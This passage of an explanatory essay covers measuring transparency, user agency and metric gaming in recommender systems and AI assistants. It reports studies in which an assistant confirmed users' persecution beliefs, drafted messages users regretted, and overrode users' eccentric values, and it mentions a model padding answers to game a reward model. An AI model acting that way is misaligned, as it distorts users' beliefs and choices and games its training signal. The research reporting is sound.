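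Asking people whether they understood is easier but less reliable than testing them. In the heatmap experiment, participants' own ratings matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites an earlier study in which inadequate explanations gave people, especially non-experts, an "illusion of understanding".

Counterfactual explanations look more promising for the woman with the loan, because they describe what would have changed the decision. If she hears "we would have lent to you if you had owed £600 less", she knows what to do. Engineers often score such explanations by sparsity, the number of inputs that would have to change, and usually prefer fewer. But "we would have lent to you if you had six years of credit history" has the same sparsity, since it also changes one input to bring her to 60. She could pay off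 £600 fairly soon, but would have to wait three years for the longer history.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such metrics with 167 people's ratings of 85 explanations of predictions about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all the explanations, six of the metrics had almost no correlation with people's overall ratings, and the seventh had a correlation of only 0.31. Combining several metrics didn't reliably predict the ratings either. People tended to prefer explanations with fewer changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. The study was too small to rule out modest relationships within each topic, and it measured which explanations people liked, which may differ from the ones they could use.

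### Readability formulas

A company can also score how easy its wording is. The Flesch Reading Ease formula, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948, is one of the most common:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text, and 100 is already very easy. The sentence that misled her, "Your card use is too high", has six words of one syllable each, so it scores 116. "Paying off six hundred pounds of your balance would have secured approval" has 12 words and 18 syllables, so it scores 68.

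The formula measures only length. A sentence gets the same score when its words are shuffled, and the formula can't detect a missing fact, a false statement or a short word with a technical meaning, such as "use" in the lender's letter. It is still an easy way to catch a privacy policy full of 60-word sentences. To find out whether people understand the letter, the lender would have to show it to them and ask what they would do next.

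### "Plain and intelligible language" in European law

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what users see, in "plain and intelligible language". Platforms must also identify the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. If users can choose between versions of the system, the control must be easy to reach. The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year.

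The law doesn't define "plain and intelligible", and *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) found that platforms and auditors interpreted the requirements very differently in the first round of audits. Pinterest took plain language to mean no acronyms or technical terms. Snap wanted "straightforward vocabulary" that is easy to understand, and TikTok wanted text for a general audience with varying technical skills. None of these definitions requires a platform to check what its users understood.

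Auditors also differed in how they checked that users' choices had any effect. This table draws on the longer version of Chapman's article, Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*:

| Platform | Its definition of "main parameters" | How the auditor examined users' options |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | None listed | Questioned managers and judged that the options were easy to reach |
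| Google/YouTube | None | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options |
| Pinterest | The most significant criteria, as in the law | Used documents and code to confirm that opting out of profiling affected the parameters |
| Snap | "Primary factors" determining the output | Inspected the code and documents behind the options |
| TikTok | "Broad categories of signals" | Inspected the options and concluded that they changed how the system performed |
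| X | None | Relied on public information and internal documents |

Chapman considers YouTube's audit the most robust on this point, because the auditor looked at the recommendations themselves. TikTok's auditor also concluded that the options worked, though the summary doesn't explain how it established this. For two other requirements, X's auditor cut back its planned tests because the necessary experts weren't available. A platform could get a favourable opinion from any of these methods, but a reader who saw only the opinion wouldn't know whether anyone had tried the control. (Whether such controls give users what they want is a separate question.)

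The definitions affect the result as much as the tests do. TikTok's broad categories (information about the user, the content and the user's interactions) would describe almost any recommender system. If these count as the main parameters, TikTok can disclose them all without telling users whether watching a video to the end matters more than liking it. Chapman wants the definition to cover specific inputs and their weights. After finding that TikTok did not comply with one part of Article 27, its auditor asked the company to evaluate its settings against its own benchmarks.

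Some of this variety is normal, since the law is new and platforms differ. Chapman doesn't think every term needs a standard definition. His comparison covers only the first round, so it can't show whether auditors have since adopted similar methods.

### Objections to transparency itself

Some critics think transparency is a poor route to accountability, however it is defined. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people can look inside a system without understanding it, and can understand it without having any power to change it. Disclosure may achieve little if the organisation has no reason to fear embarrassment or punishment. An organisation can also release so much material that nobody finds the important part. Transparency also places a heavy burden on individuals, who are expected to find the information, interpret it and act on it. The woman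 with the loan had access to a full technical document, but she could not reasonably be expected to work out the scoring formula from it.

In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't follow. If they must justify every decision to the public, they may invent reasons that sound acceptable, or avoid decisions they can't easily defend. A loan officer who has worked in a fishing town for twenty years might know which families will repay after a bad season. If her bank judges her by the share of decisions she justifies with a reason from a standard list, she will probably either choose a reason that isn't her real one or stop making those loans.

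Nguyen acknowledges that transparency also exposes bias and corruption, and he thinks institutions have to accept an uncomfortable compromise. His objection is strongest for decisions that depend on experience and local knowledge, and weaker for the lender's formula, which has no tacit expertise to protect. Loan officers' private judgement can also conceal prejudice.

Disclosure can work even when most people never read it, which is the best reply to both objections. Researchers noticed that some ratios in New York's published hiring audits were mathematically impossible, so applicants didn't have to find the faults themselves. The Transparency Index similarly lets journalists and customers see which companies have stopped answering a question. Kuehnert and colleagues found that even a vague form can be useful if a buyer uses it to start a conversation. One vendor wrote that it manages bias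 through "a mandatory human review process", which at least lets an agency ask who does the reviewing and what they look for.

This reply depends on outsiders having the time and skill to investigate, and some power to act on what they find. A city about to sign a contract can refuse to buy until the vendor answers, but the researchers in New York could only publish their findings.

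## User agency: options, control and autonomy

A man who is trying to give up gambling keeps seeing sports betting videos on TikTok. The app has a "Not interested" button, so he has an option. He has control only if pressing the button gets rid of the videos. Even if it does, he might stay up searching for more of them and wish the next morning that he hadn't. He would then have control but not autonomy, because he wasn't acting on an aim he regards as his own.

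User agency involves options, control and autonomy, which are not equally easy to measure. A company can count options from its own product records, but testing control takes an experiment. To measure autonomy, or whether people act on their own aims, a researcher first has to decide what makes an aim someone's own, which philosophers dispute.

### What makes an aim one's own

Philosophers use the term "autonomy" for acting on one's own aims. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt proposed an account based on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Two men might watch the same betting videos for two hours. One is a gambler who wants to stop wanting to watch them, so he acts against the desire he identifies with. The other is happy to be a betting fan. On Frankfurt's account only the second man acts freely, although their viewing records are identical.

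Gerald Dworkin understood autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and then accept them or try to change them. He added that manipulation must not have distorted the reflection, a condition he called procedural independence. Accounts like his are procedural because they concern how a person came to hold or endorse an aim, not whether the aim is good. Under them, a nun who has taken a vow of obedience can be autonomous. The usual objection is that upbringing shapes what people endorse. For example, a woman who grew up being told that her opinions don't matter may sincerely approve of deferring to her husband.

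Relational accounts of autonomy, developed by Catriona Mackenzie, Natalie Stoljar and other feminist philosophers, address cases like hers. On these accounts, people form and pursue aims through relationships, so autonomy depends on social conditions such as respect and freedom from domination. Some relational theorists think these conditions only help or hinder autonomy, while others think they are part of it, so that a dominated person isn't autonomous even if she approves of her situation.

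Psychologists use the word "autonomy" differently again. In Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, autonomy is a basic psychological need, along with competence and connection to other people. It is the experience of endorsing what one does instead of feeling pressured into it, so someone who willingly relies on others can still be autonomous. Researchers can measure it with questionnaires, which is a big practical advantage, but a person who has been skilfully manipulated may report feeling no pressure.

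### Settings, watch time and ratings

The number of settings measures options, but not autonomy in any of these senses. A platform could raise its score by adding switches that do nothing. *SteerEval* (2026), a framework for testing recommender systems, sets more demanding criteria: users should be able to see how to make a change, the system should support the changes they want, and steering shouldn't take too much effort. The rate at which people use a setting is a slightly better measure than the number of settings because it reflects what users do, but it is hard to interpret without knowing why they use the setting.

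Watch time and clicks measure engagement. Companies that treat engagement as evidence of what people want are relying on revealed preference, the idea from economics that people's preferences can be inferred from their choices. This inference is useful because people often misreport what they like. A viewer who claims to love documentaries may never finish one. But it leaves out whether people want to have the desires they act on, which Frankfurt thought mattered. Two hours of betting videos add the same watch time whether the viewer is trying to quit or is happy to be a fan.

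In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far engagement and stated preferences diverge on Twitter. They asked users about tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm and tweets from a reverse-chronological feed. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to political opponents, and users said these made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected, so at least on politics, what it inferred from their behaviour was a poor match for what they said they wanted.

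The researchers also looked at what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences instead. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility, but it might have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Such a feed would be a success if agency means getting what one asks for, but someone who also wants to understand her opponents might disagree.

This study covered Twitter before it became X, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Later evidence from AI assistants suggests that asking people what they think also has problems. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, from Anthropic and elsewhere, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a larger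 share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice and regretted it, presumably because they knew something had gone wrong.

A satisfaction score is decent evidence of whether people enjoyed an interaction. It comes closer to measuring autonomy in the psychologists' sense if the survey includes questions about whether people felt free or pressured, and not just how satisfied they were. The score doesn't show whether their beliefs were true or whether they will still approve of the interaction next month.

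### Reachability

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, proposed measuring control directly. An item is reachable for a user if some change she is allowed to make to her ratings would cause the system to recommend it. For each item *i*, an auditor looks for the easiest such change:

minimise cost(r; r₀), subject to *i* being in π(r)

Here r₀ is her present set of ratings, r is a changed set, π(r) is what the system recommends from r, and the cost is how far she would have to depart from her present or predicted ratings. If no allowed change gets the item recommended, it is unreachable. Her recourse is the share of unseen items that she can reach.

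Many recommender systems describe films and viewers with lists of numbers. Suppose a simple system gives each film a score for action and a score for romance, and gives each viewer a weight of zero or more for each genre. It multiplies each of a film's scores by the viewer's weight for that genre, adds the results, and recommends the film with the highest total.

| Viewer's weights (action, romance) | Film A (3, 0) | Film B (0, 3) | Film C (1, 1) |
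|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Film C mixes action and romance, but it loses even for a viewer who likes both equally, and no other weights would put it first. If the weights are x and y, film C scores x + y, while the better of A and B always scores at least 1.5 times that. Her recourse is therefore two films out of three. Film C could come first only after she had watched A or B and the system had removed it from the list, which would help little in a catalogue of ten thousand films. If film C were (2, 2), it would score 2 for the balanced viewer and come first.

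Dean and colleagues audited models trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from the website MovieLens. In the smallest model, which described each film with 16 numbers, they found that only about 60% of films were available to any user who had seen fewer than 100, though their test can miss some available films. In the largest models, which used 256 or 512 numbers per film, about 99% were available. The unavailable films tended to be unpopular, and never being recommended makes it harder for a film to become popular.

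When users could react to only five new films, however, the smaller models gave them more recourse than the larger ones, because a user needs to control more ratings to steer a model with more dimensions. An auditor who lets users edit their whole history may therefore rank two systems differently from one who lets them react only to what they see.

Reachability measures a user's control, whatever the user's aims. It applies equally to a gambler who wants to see fewer betting videos and to one who wants to see more. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who wants to change careers. If she has the right qualifications but can't get a job site to show her the new kind of job, however much she changes her profile and searches, the site gives her too little agency.

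A user can also lose control because of what other people do. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends reachability over several rounds of recommendations and adds a measure of stability, which is how little a user's recommendations change when other users alter their behaviour. In the paper's tests, a standard model gave users more reach than a more complex neural network but was less stable. Combining reach and stability into a single agency score would require deciding how much of one is worth how much of the other.

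In the newest test of this kind, *Can We Steer the Black-Box?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), teams of AI agents acted as simulated users and tried to steer recommender systems towards particular films or toys. After 200 rounds, the agents in the best team had together found only about 55% of their targets. Rare items were hard to reach, as expected, but so were some common ones. After 20 rounds, the agents had found 19.6% of war films but only 6.4% of romances, apparently because romances are too varied for the system to represent clearly as a category. These experiments used stored datasets, and more capable agents might have done better, but few real people would try for 200 rounds.

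### Do the buttons work?

Platforms seldom let outsiders examine their models, so researchers test the controls from the user's side. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a report for Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, describes the largest such test of YouTube. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups in which the button secretly did different things, such as sending YouTube a "dislike" or doing nothing. The do-nothing group served as a placebo, since its members also rejected videos but YouTube received no feedback.

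Compared with the placebo, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of recommendations similar to the rejected video. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Mozilla concluded that none of the controls was really effective, and many of the people it surveyed had reached the same view by trial and error.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result for the same button. Their automated accounts watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of those recommendations from the homepage on average, more than any other method they tried. Almost nothing worked on the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays.

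Both figures can be right because they reflect different kinds of use. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and may have gone on watching similar videos, whereas Liu and colleagues' accounts were used consistently for a single goal. The 88% is therefore closer to what the button can do for a very determined user, and the 11% to what it did for ordinary users. A company would cite the 88% to advertise its controls, while a campaigner would cite the 11%.

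More recently, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran a similar test on TikTok's mobile app. They found a way to copy an account's viewing history onto new accounts, so that they could give accounts with the same past different behaviour and compare what happened. Starting from accounts that had watched a lot of cooking videos, they measured how many more TikTok showed:

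| What the account did next | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking. So the button worked, although TikTok hides it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

The researchers then had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again, to see whether it returned. They ran this five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. After skipping, the topic returned in all five cooking runs, four fitness runs and two betting runs. After "Not interested", it returned in two cooking runs, two fitness runs and one betting run. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, but whether it is a failure depends on the person, and TikTok receives the same signal either way. Someone who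 has rediscovered cooking will be glad to see the topic return, but for a gambler trying to avoid betting videos, one evening of watching them could undo 200 videos' worth of effort.

Such results soon go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests after three years and found significant changes. Small differences in how the simulated users behaved also affected the results. Another common objection, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), is that automated accounts don't have the preferences of real users, so it is hard to separate the algorithm's own effects from the user preferences it has learned. Copied accounts address part of this objection, because any difference between them must come from what they did after being copied or from chance. As Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge, though, they can't show whether the change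 is big enough to satisfy a real person.

### Measuring agency in AI assistants

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude responds to almost any request, so reachability matters less. The greater worry is that people will let it do their thinking, or that it will talk them into something. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, test six behaviours that they think support agency:

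- asking clarifying questions
- respecting the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
- encouraging learning
- maintaining social boundaries

Each behaviour has 500 tests. A language model wrote them, and a separate run of the same model screened them. A different model marks each answer by deducting points from ten. For example, if a student asks for guidance on a statistics problem but doesn't want to be told the answer, an assistant that gives the full solution loses seven points.

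Average scores across 25 models ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting values. Anthropic's models did best overall and scored 59.5% on leaving important decisions to users, compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But Anthropic's had the lowest score, 25.1%, on respecting values. Those tests involve users with eccentric priorities, such as caring more about palindromes than money, and the models kept steering them back towards money. Scores also changed between versions, from 93.5% on social boundaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 12.7% for the later Claude 4 Sonnet. Companies have since replaced even the newest models in the study, which date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

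The six behaviours reflect different conceptions of autonomy. The test for respecting eccentric values uses a procedural conception, since it doesn't penalise users for wanting odd things. Leaving decisions to the user is based on the assumption that independence matters, which self-determination theory doesn't require. The test for social boundaries deducts points when an assistant agrees to be a user's companion, even if the user asked for one. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people mark a sample of the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, individuals' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The marking model's agreement with the average person was higher, at 0.58, but that still leaves much room for disagreement about what counts as supporting agency.

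HumanAgencyBench tests how assistants respond to invented requests. Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied what happens to real users, mainly through about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. This is close to a procedural account, but it also requires accurate beliefs. Since someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which a language model rated from "none" to "severe" for each conversation.

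The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' theories that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

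The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. Many of these users said the message hadn't felt like their own. The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, because people would have had to notice the problem and return to the same conversation to mention it.

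These are the best figures available on real use, but they are still rough. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The study also couldn't follow people across conversations, which matters a lot for a harm that may build up over months.

### Three hard cases

A woman with two jobs and a sick father might gladly let an assistant run much of her life, including picking her flat, writing to her sister and telling her which invitations to accept. If she never opens the settings, a metric based on their use would give her a low score. The assistant would lose points on HumanAgencyBench for making important decisions. Under Sharma, McCain and colleagues' definition, deferring to the assistant doesn't by itself make her disempowered, just as relying on GPS doesn't disempower someone who can't navigate by the stars.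 But their rating scale treats outsourcing many decisions across different areas of life as severe potential for distorted action, so her conversations would probably be flagged.

On a procedural account, a user with little time who delegates decisions is autonomous if she would endorse the arrangement on reflection. A low agency score is a reason to ask her about the arrangement and check that she could take the decisions back if she wanted to. A relational theorist would also ask why she has so little time. High satisfaction wouldn't answer that question, because she could be grateful for the help and still have had no decent alternative.

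In the second, harder case, a teenager joins a video app with wide interests, and a year later he wants to watch almost nothing except bodybuilding. He watches for hours, says he loves it, and could easily change his feed, so engagement, satisfaction and reachability would all be high. He also meets Frankfurt's condition, since he wants to have the desires he has. The problem may be how he came to have them, which no measurement taken today can show.

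A narrow feed doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Akpinar and colleagues mention an Instagram user who watches only dog videos, even when the app offers others, and a researcher who uses Twitter purely for work. Everyone's tastes are also shaped by outside influences, including parents and friends. The philosopher John Christman suggested asking whether a person would reject the way a desire developed if they understood how it happened. A company could approximate this by showing a user how their feed had changed over the year and asking what they think. It could also assign new users to different feeds at random and compare their interests later. This would show how much influence the app has, but not whether that influence is objectionable.

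The last case is a control that people rarely use, YouTube's "Not interested" button. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu and colleagues found that 44% didn't know the button existed. Of those who did, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. So about 54% of all respondents had not used it, and roughly four in five of these non-users didn't know it existed. A product team that saw only the usage figures might have concluded that most people were happy with their recommendations.

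Low use of a control can mean that people tried it and gave up, or that they like having it available in case they need it. High use can mean that people keep trying the control because it doesn't work. The rate of use is informative only alongside a survey of who knows about the control and an experiment that tests what it does.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act deals mainly with options and control. Article 27 requires platforms to explain their recommender systems and make any choices easy to reach. Article 38 also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is "not based on profiling", meaning it doesn't use personal data to predict what someone will like. Article 25 comes closest to protecting autonomy, because it bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to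 make free and informed decisions.

A company could comply with Article 38 on paper by adding one menu item. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom argued in court that Meta had done little more than this on Facebook and Instagram. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the feed without profiling was hard to find, and that a user who chose it was switched back to the profiled feed after closing the app or moving from one section to another. In October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to preserve users' choice.

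A tester could have caught this problem with a simple test of persistence, by choosing the feed, closing the app and reopening it to see whether the choice had been kept. Counting the settings would not have revealed it, nor would a one-off test of whether the button worked. The persistence test measures control, has an obvious pass mark and requires no theory of autonomy.

Reachability can conflict with the law's approach. A feed that shows everyone the same popular videos involves no profiling, but nothing a user does will change it, so her reachability is zero for all other videos. She might choose it for that reason if she is tired of an app guessing what she wants. The option that matters to her is leaving the personalised feed, and an auditor who scored each feed separately would miss the value of that option. A user who wants to avoid profiling and still decide what she sees could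 use a chronological feed of accounts she follows.

### Is measuring agency paternalistic?

A critic could object that such measurement lets researchers decide which of other people's desires are really theirs. On this view, an auditor has no standing to say that a man who watches betting videos for two hours didn't want to, and engagement metrics at least treat his behaviour as evidence of what he wants.

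This objection hardly applies to measures of control. Mozilla relied on volunteers' own judgement of what they didn't want to see when it tested whether YouTube respected their rejections. Reachability doesn't favour one aim over another. Engagement is also less neutral than the critic suggests, because a company that ranks videos by watch time has already given the gambler's impulse at midnight more weight than the resolution he made that morning.

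The objection is much stronger against measures of whether people's aims are their own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues insist that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant which substitutes its own values risks disempowering them, even when this is well intended. Yet their method relies on a language model to interpret a single conversation, and the model may mistake a considered decision to take advice for a loss of judgement. HumanAgencyBench has a similar difficulty with people who want an AI companion, and with experienced users who prefer a quick answer to a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues accept this limitation of their benchmark and advise against treating its scores as a ranking or a target to maximise.

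Paternalism usually means interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her consent. Measurement alone doesn't do this, but a company's response to the results might. If a company finds that many users regret sending messages an assistant wrote, it could make the assistant refuse to write them, but that would also deny help to the users who were glad of it. Or it could have the assistant ask, before drafting a break-up message, whether the user wants a finished text or help working out what to say. It could likewise offer a gambler a setting that keeps betting videos out of his feed for six months, even if he starts watching them again. The setting would limit his later choices, but with his consent.

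## What happens when a metric becomes a target

Around 1970, a school programme in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, paid contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, based on how much the children's test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to the test. The same test had probably been a decent measure of what a child knew before the contractors' pay depended on the scores.

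A metric can thus have good construct validity when an organisation chooses it and lose that validity once somebody's pay, ranking or legal risk depends on the result. The economist Charles Goodhart had central banks in mind when he wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount how several banks set targets for monetary measures that had moved in step with inflation, and how the relationship usually broke down afterwards. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audits of British universities.

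Making a metric a target can also damage the process it measures. Under Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts "the social processes it is intended to monitor". In Texarkana, the scores stopped being informative, and the children also missed lessons they needed.

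### Four ways for a target to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which can operate together. One of them, selection on noise, needs no bad behaviour at all. Suppose an auditor scores hiring tools on some agreed conception of fairness, using small samples of applicants, so that

score = value + noise

Suppose also that the tools' real values average 50, the noise averages zero, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The best estimate of a tool's real value is then

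50 + (score − 50) × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of noise)

Both variances are 100, so the fraction is one half. A tool that scores 80 is 30 points above average, but its expected value is only 65, which is 15 points above average. Top scorers tend to be both good and lucky. A buyer who expects 80 will be disappointed, but 65 is still much better than the 50 expected from a tool picked at random.

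Choosing tools by their scores is riskier when a few scores contain very large errors. In a hypothetical audit, 1,000 tools have real values spread evenly between 40 and 60. The auditor scores 990 of them perfectly, but a coding mistake adds 40 points to the scores of the other ten, whose real values average 50. Those ten get the highest scores, so choosing the top ten is no better than choosing at random, while the top 100 have an average real value of about 58. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a more general version in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score is still some evidence of higher value among the top scorers, though weaker evidence than elsewhere. If very large errors are common enough, a higher score among the top scorers can be a sign of lower value.

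The second mechanism is pushing a proxy beyond the range where it worked. Shorter sentences usually make a privacy policy easier to read, so readability formulas score them higher. But a company that keeps shortening its sentences will end up with four-word fragments that score very well and that nobody can follow. The German foresters Schmer-Galunder describes had a similar problem, since the timber yields that looked like success came from a forest unlike any they had managed before.

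A target also fails when people act on something that correlates with the value but doesn't cause it. People who have control over their feeds may open the settings menu more often. If a company repeatedly prompts everyone to open the menu, the count rises but nobody gains any control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of an AI system that learns to write longer answers because informative answers tend to be long, even though padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

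The last mechanism is deliberate gaming. In the 2000s, England's health service penalised hospitals that kept emergency patients waiting more than four hours. According to Thomas and Uminsky, some hospitals made patients wait in queues of ambulances, cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, or put trolleys in corridors and classified them as beds. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time.

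Different mechanisms need different remedies. A larger sample, for example, reduces noise but does not stop a hospital from keeping patients in ambulances to meet a waiting-time target.

### Levelling down

A fairness target can do harm even when everyone is honest and the data are perfect. Most group metrics measure a gap between groups, which a developer can close either by helping the worse-off group or by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) criticises the second approach, known as "levelling down".

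They imagine a tool that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that 100 patients in each group will develop the disease:

| Version of the tool | Cancers caught, white patients | Cancers caught, Black patients | Gap | Cancers missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Flags more Black patients | 80 | 70 | 10 | 50 |
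| Also flags fewer white patients | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |

For the second version, the developers flag more of the Black patients the model is unsure about. This catches ten more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. If flagging even more of them would cause too many false alarms, the only way left to close the gap is to flag fewer white patients. The third version does this, and it satisfies equal opportunity perfectly but misses ten more cancers. Someone who saw only the "Gap" column would think each version improved on the one before.

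Developers seldom deliberately meet a fairness target by making a group worse off. Standard methods search for the most accurate model that meets the target. Changing the model's least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain some of these, so the software raises one group's results and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this when they ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the average true positive rate for every group. Fairness reports usually give only the gap between groups, so a user wouldn't find out which groups had become worse off.

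Some losses are justified because they allow another group to gain. If a hospital can afford only a fixed number of scans, giving more to Black patients means giving fewer to white patients. Hiring often involves the same trade-off because the number of vacancies is limited. Levelling down can also be a useful protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anybody until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. But using a toolkit to lower one group's results serves no such purpose, and improving cancer detection for one patient doesn't usually require worsening it for another.

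Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing the gap with a minimum for every group, such as catching at least 70% of cancers. The second version of the tool passes that test, and its developers get no credit for missing more cancers among white patients. When the researchers raised the minimum selection rate in tests on census data, the lower group's rate rose until it matched the higher group's, and then both rose together. Accuracy fell as the minimum rose. The published results come from the model's training data, so results for new people may be worse.

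### Trying until the ratio passes

A company can meet a fairness target by luck if it tries often enough. Suppose a hiring tool would fail the four-fifths rule if tested on all applicants, but has a 20% chance of passing on any one small sample. If the company tests it on ten separate samples, the chance of at least one pass is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and the company can then publish only a passing result.

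A developer can test a model repeatedly and report only the result that looks fairest. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, call this discrimination-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, where researchers try different analyses until one looks statistically significant. They trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using software that tries to equalise the rates of favourable predictions for men and women. They trained each type ten times, each time with a different split of the data into training and test sets. For logistic regression, the gap between men's and women's rates averaged 20.1 percentage points, about twice as large as for the other types. On its most favourable split the gap was 6.7 points, so a lender that reported only that split could make the least fair of the four types look like the fairest while giving an accurate figure.

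People can do this without meaning to, by testing once and stopping if they like the result. A good result may also not hold elsewhere. In another of the paper's experiments, a logistic regression model had a gap of 8.7 points in one part of Boston and 30.6 points in another.

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes a related trick, in which a company calculates several fairness metrics, reports the ones it passes and suppresses the rest. It calls Northpointe's defence of its own tool, COMPAS, arguably the most famous case. That seems harsh to me, because predictive parity is a respectable criterion and ProPublica had also relied on metrics that supported its side.

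An honest search for a fairer model looks almost the same from outside. According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), models retrained on different samples often vary more in their selection gaps than in their accuracy, so retraining can produce a less discriminatory model with little loss of accuracy. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) tested a procedure that trains 100 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap. On a large census dataset, the reduction held up on data not used to choose the model. On a small credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the reduction wasn't statistically significant.

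A company can try many models without making its result suspect, but it needs to check the one it chooses on fresh data and disclose the ones it rejects. Black and colleagues want developers to register their fairness tests in advance, document every analysis, and give customers a way to test the tool on their own applicants.

### Facebook's "meaningful" interactions

Platforms have changed their targets and justified the changes as better for users, with mixed results. In 2012 YouTube defended its focus on watch time by saying that when viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier". Thomas and Uminsky cite a former YouTube engineer, Guillaume Chaslot, who says this focus rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that all other media lie to them keep watching YouTube.

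In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Engineers had to turn "meaningful" into a formula. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021, a like was worth one point, a simple reshare five and a substantial comment thirty.

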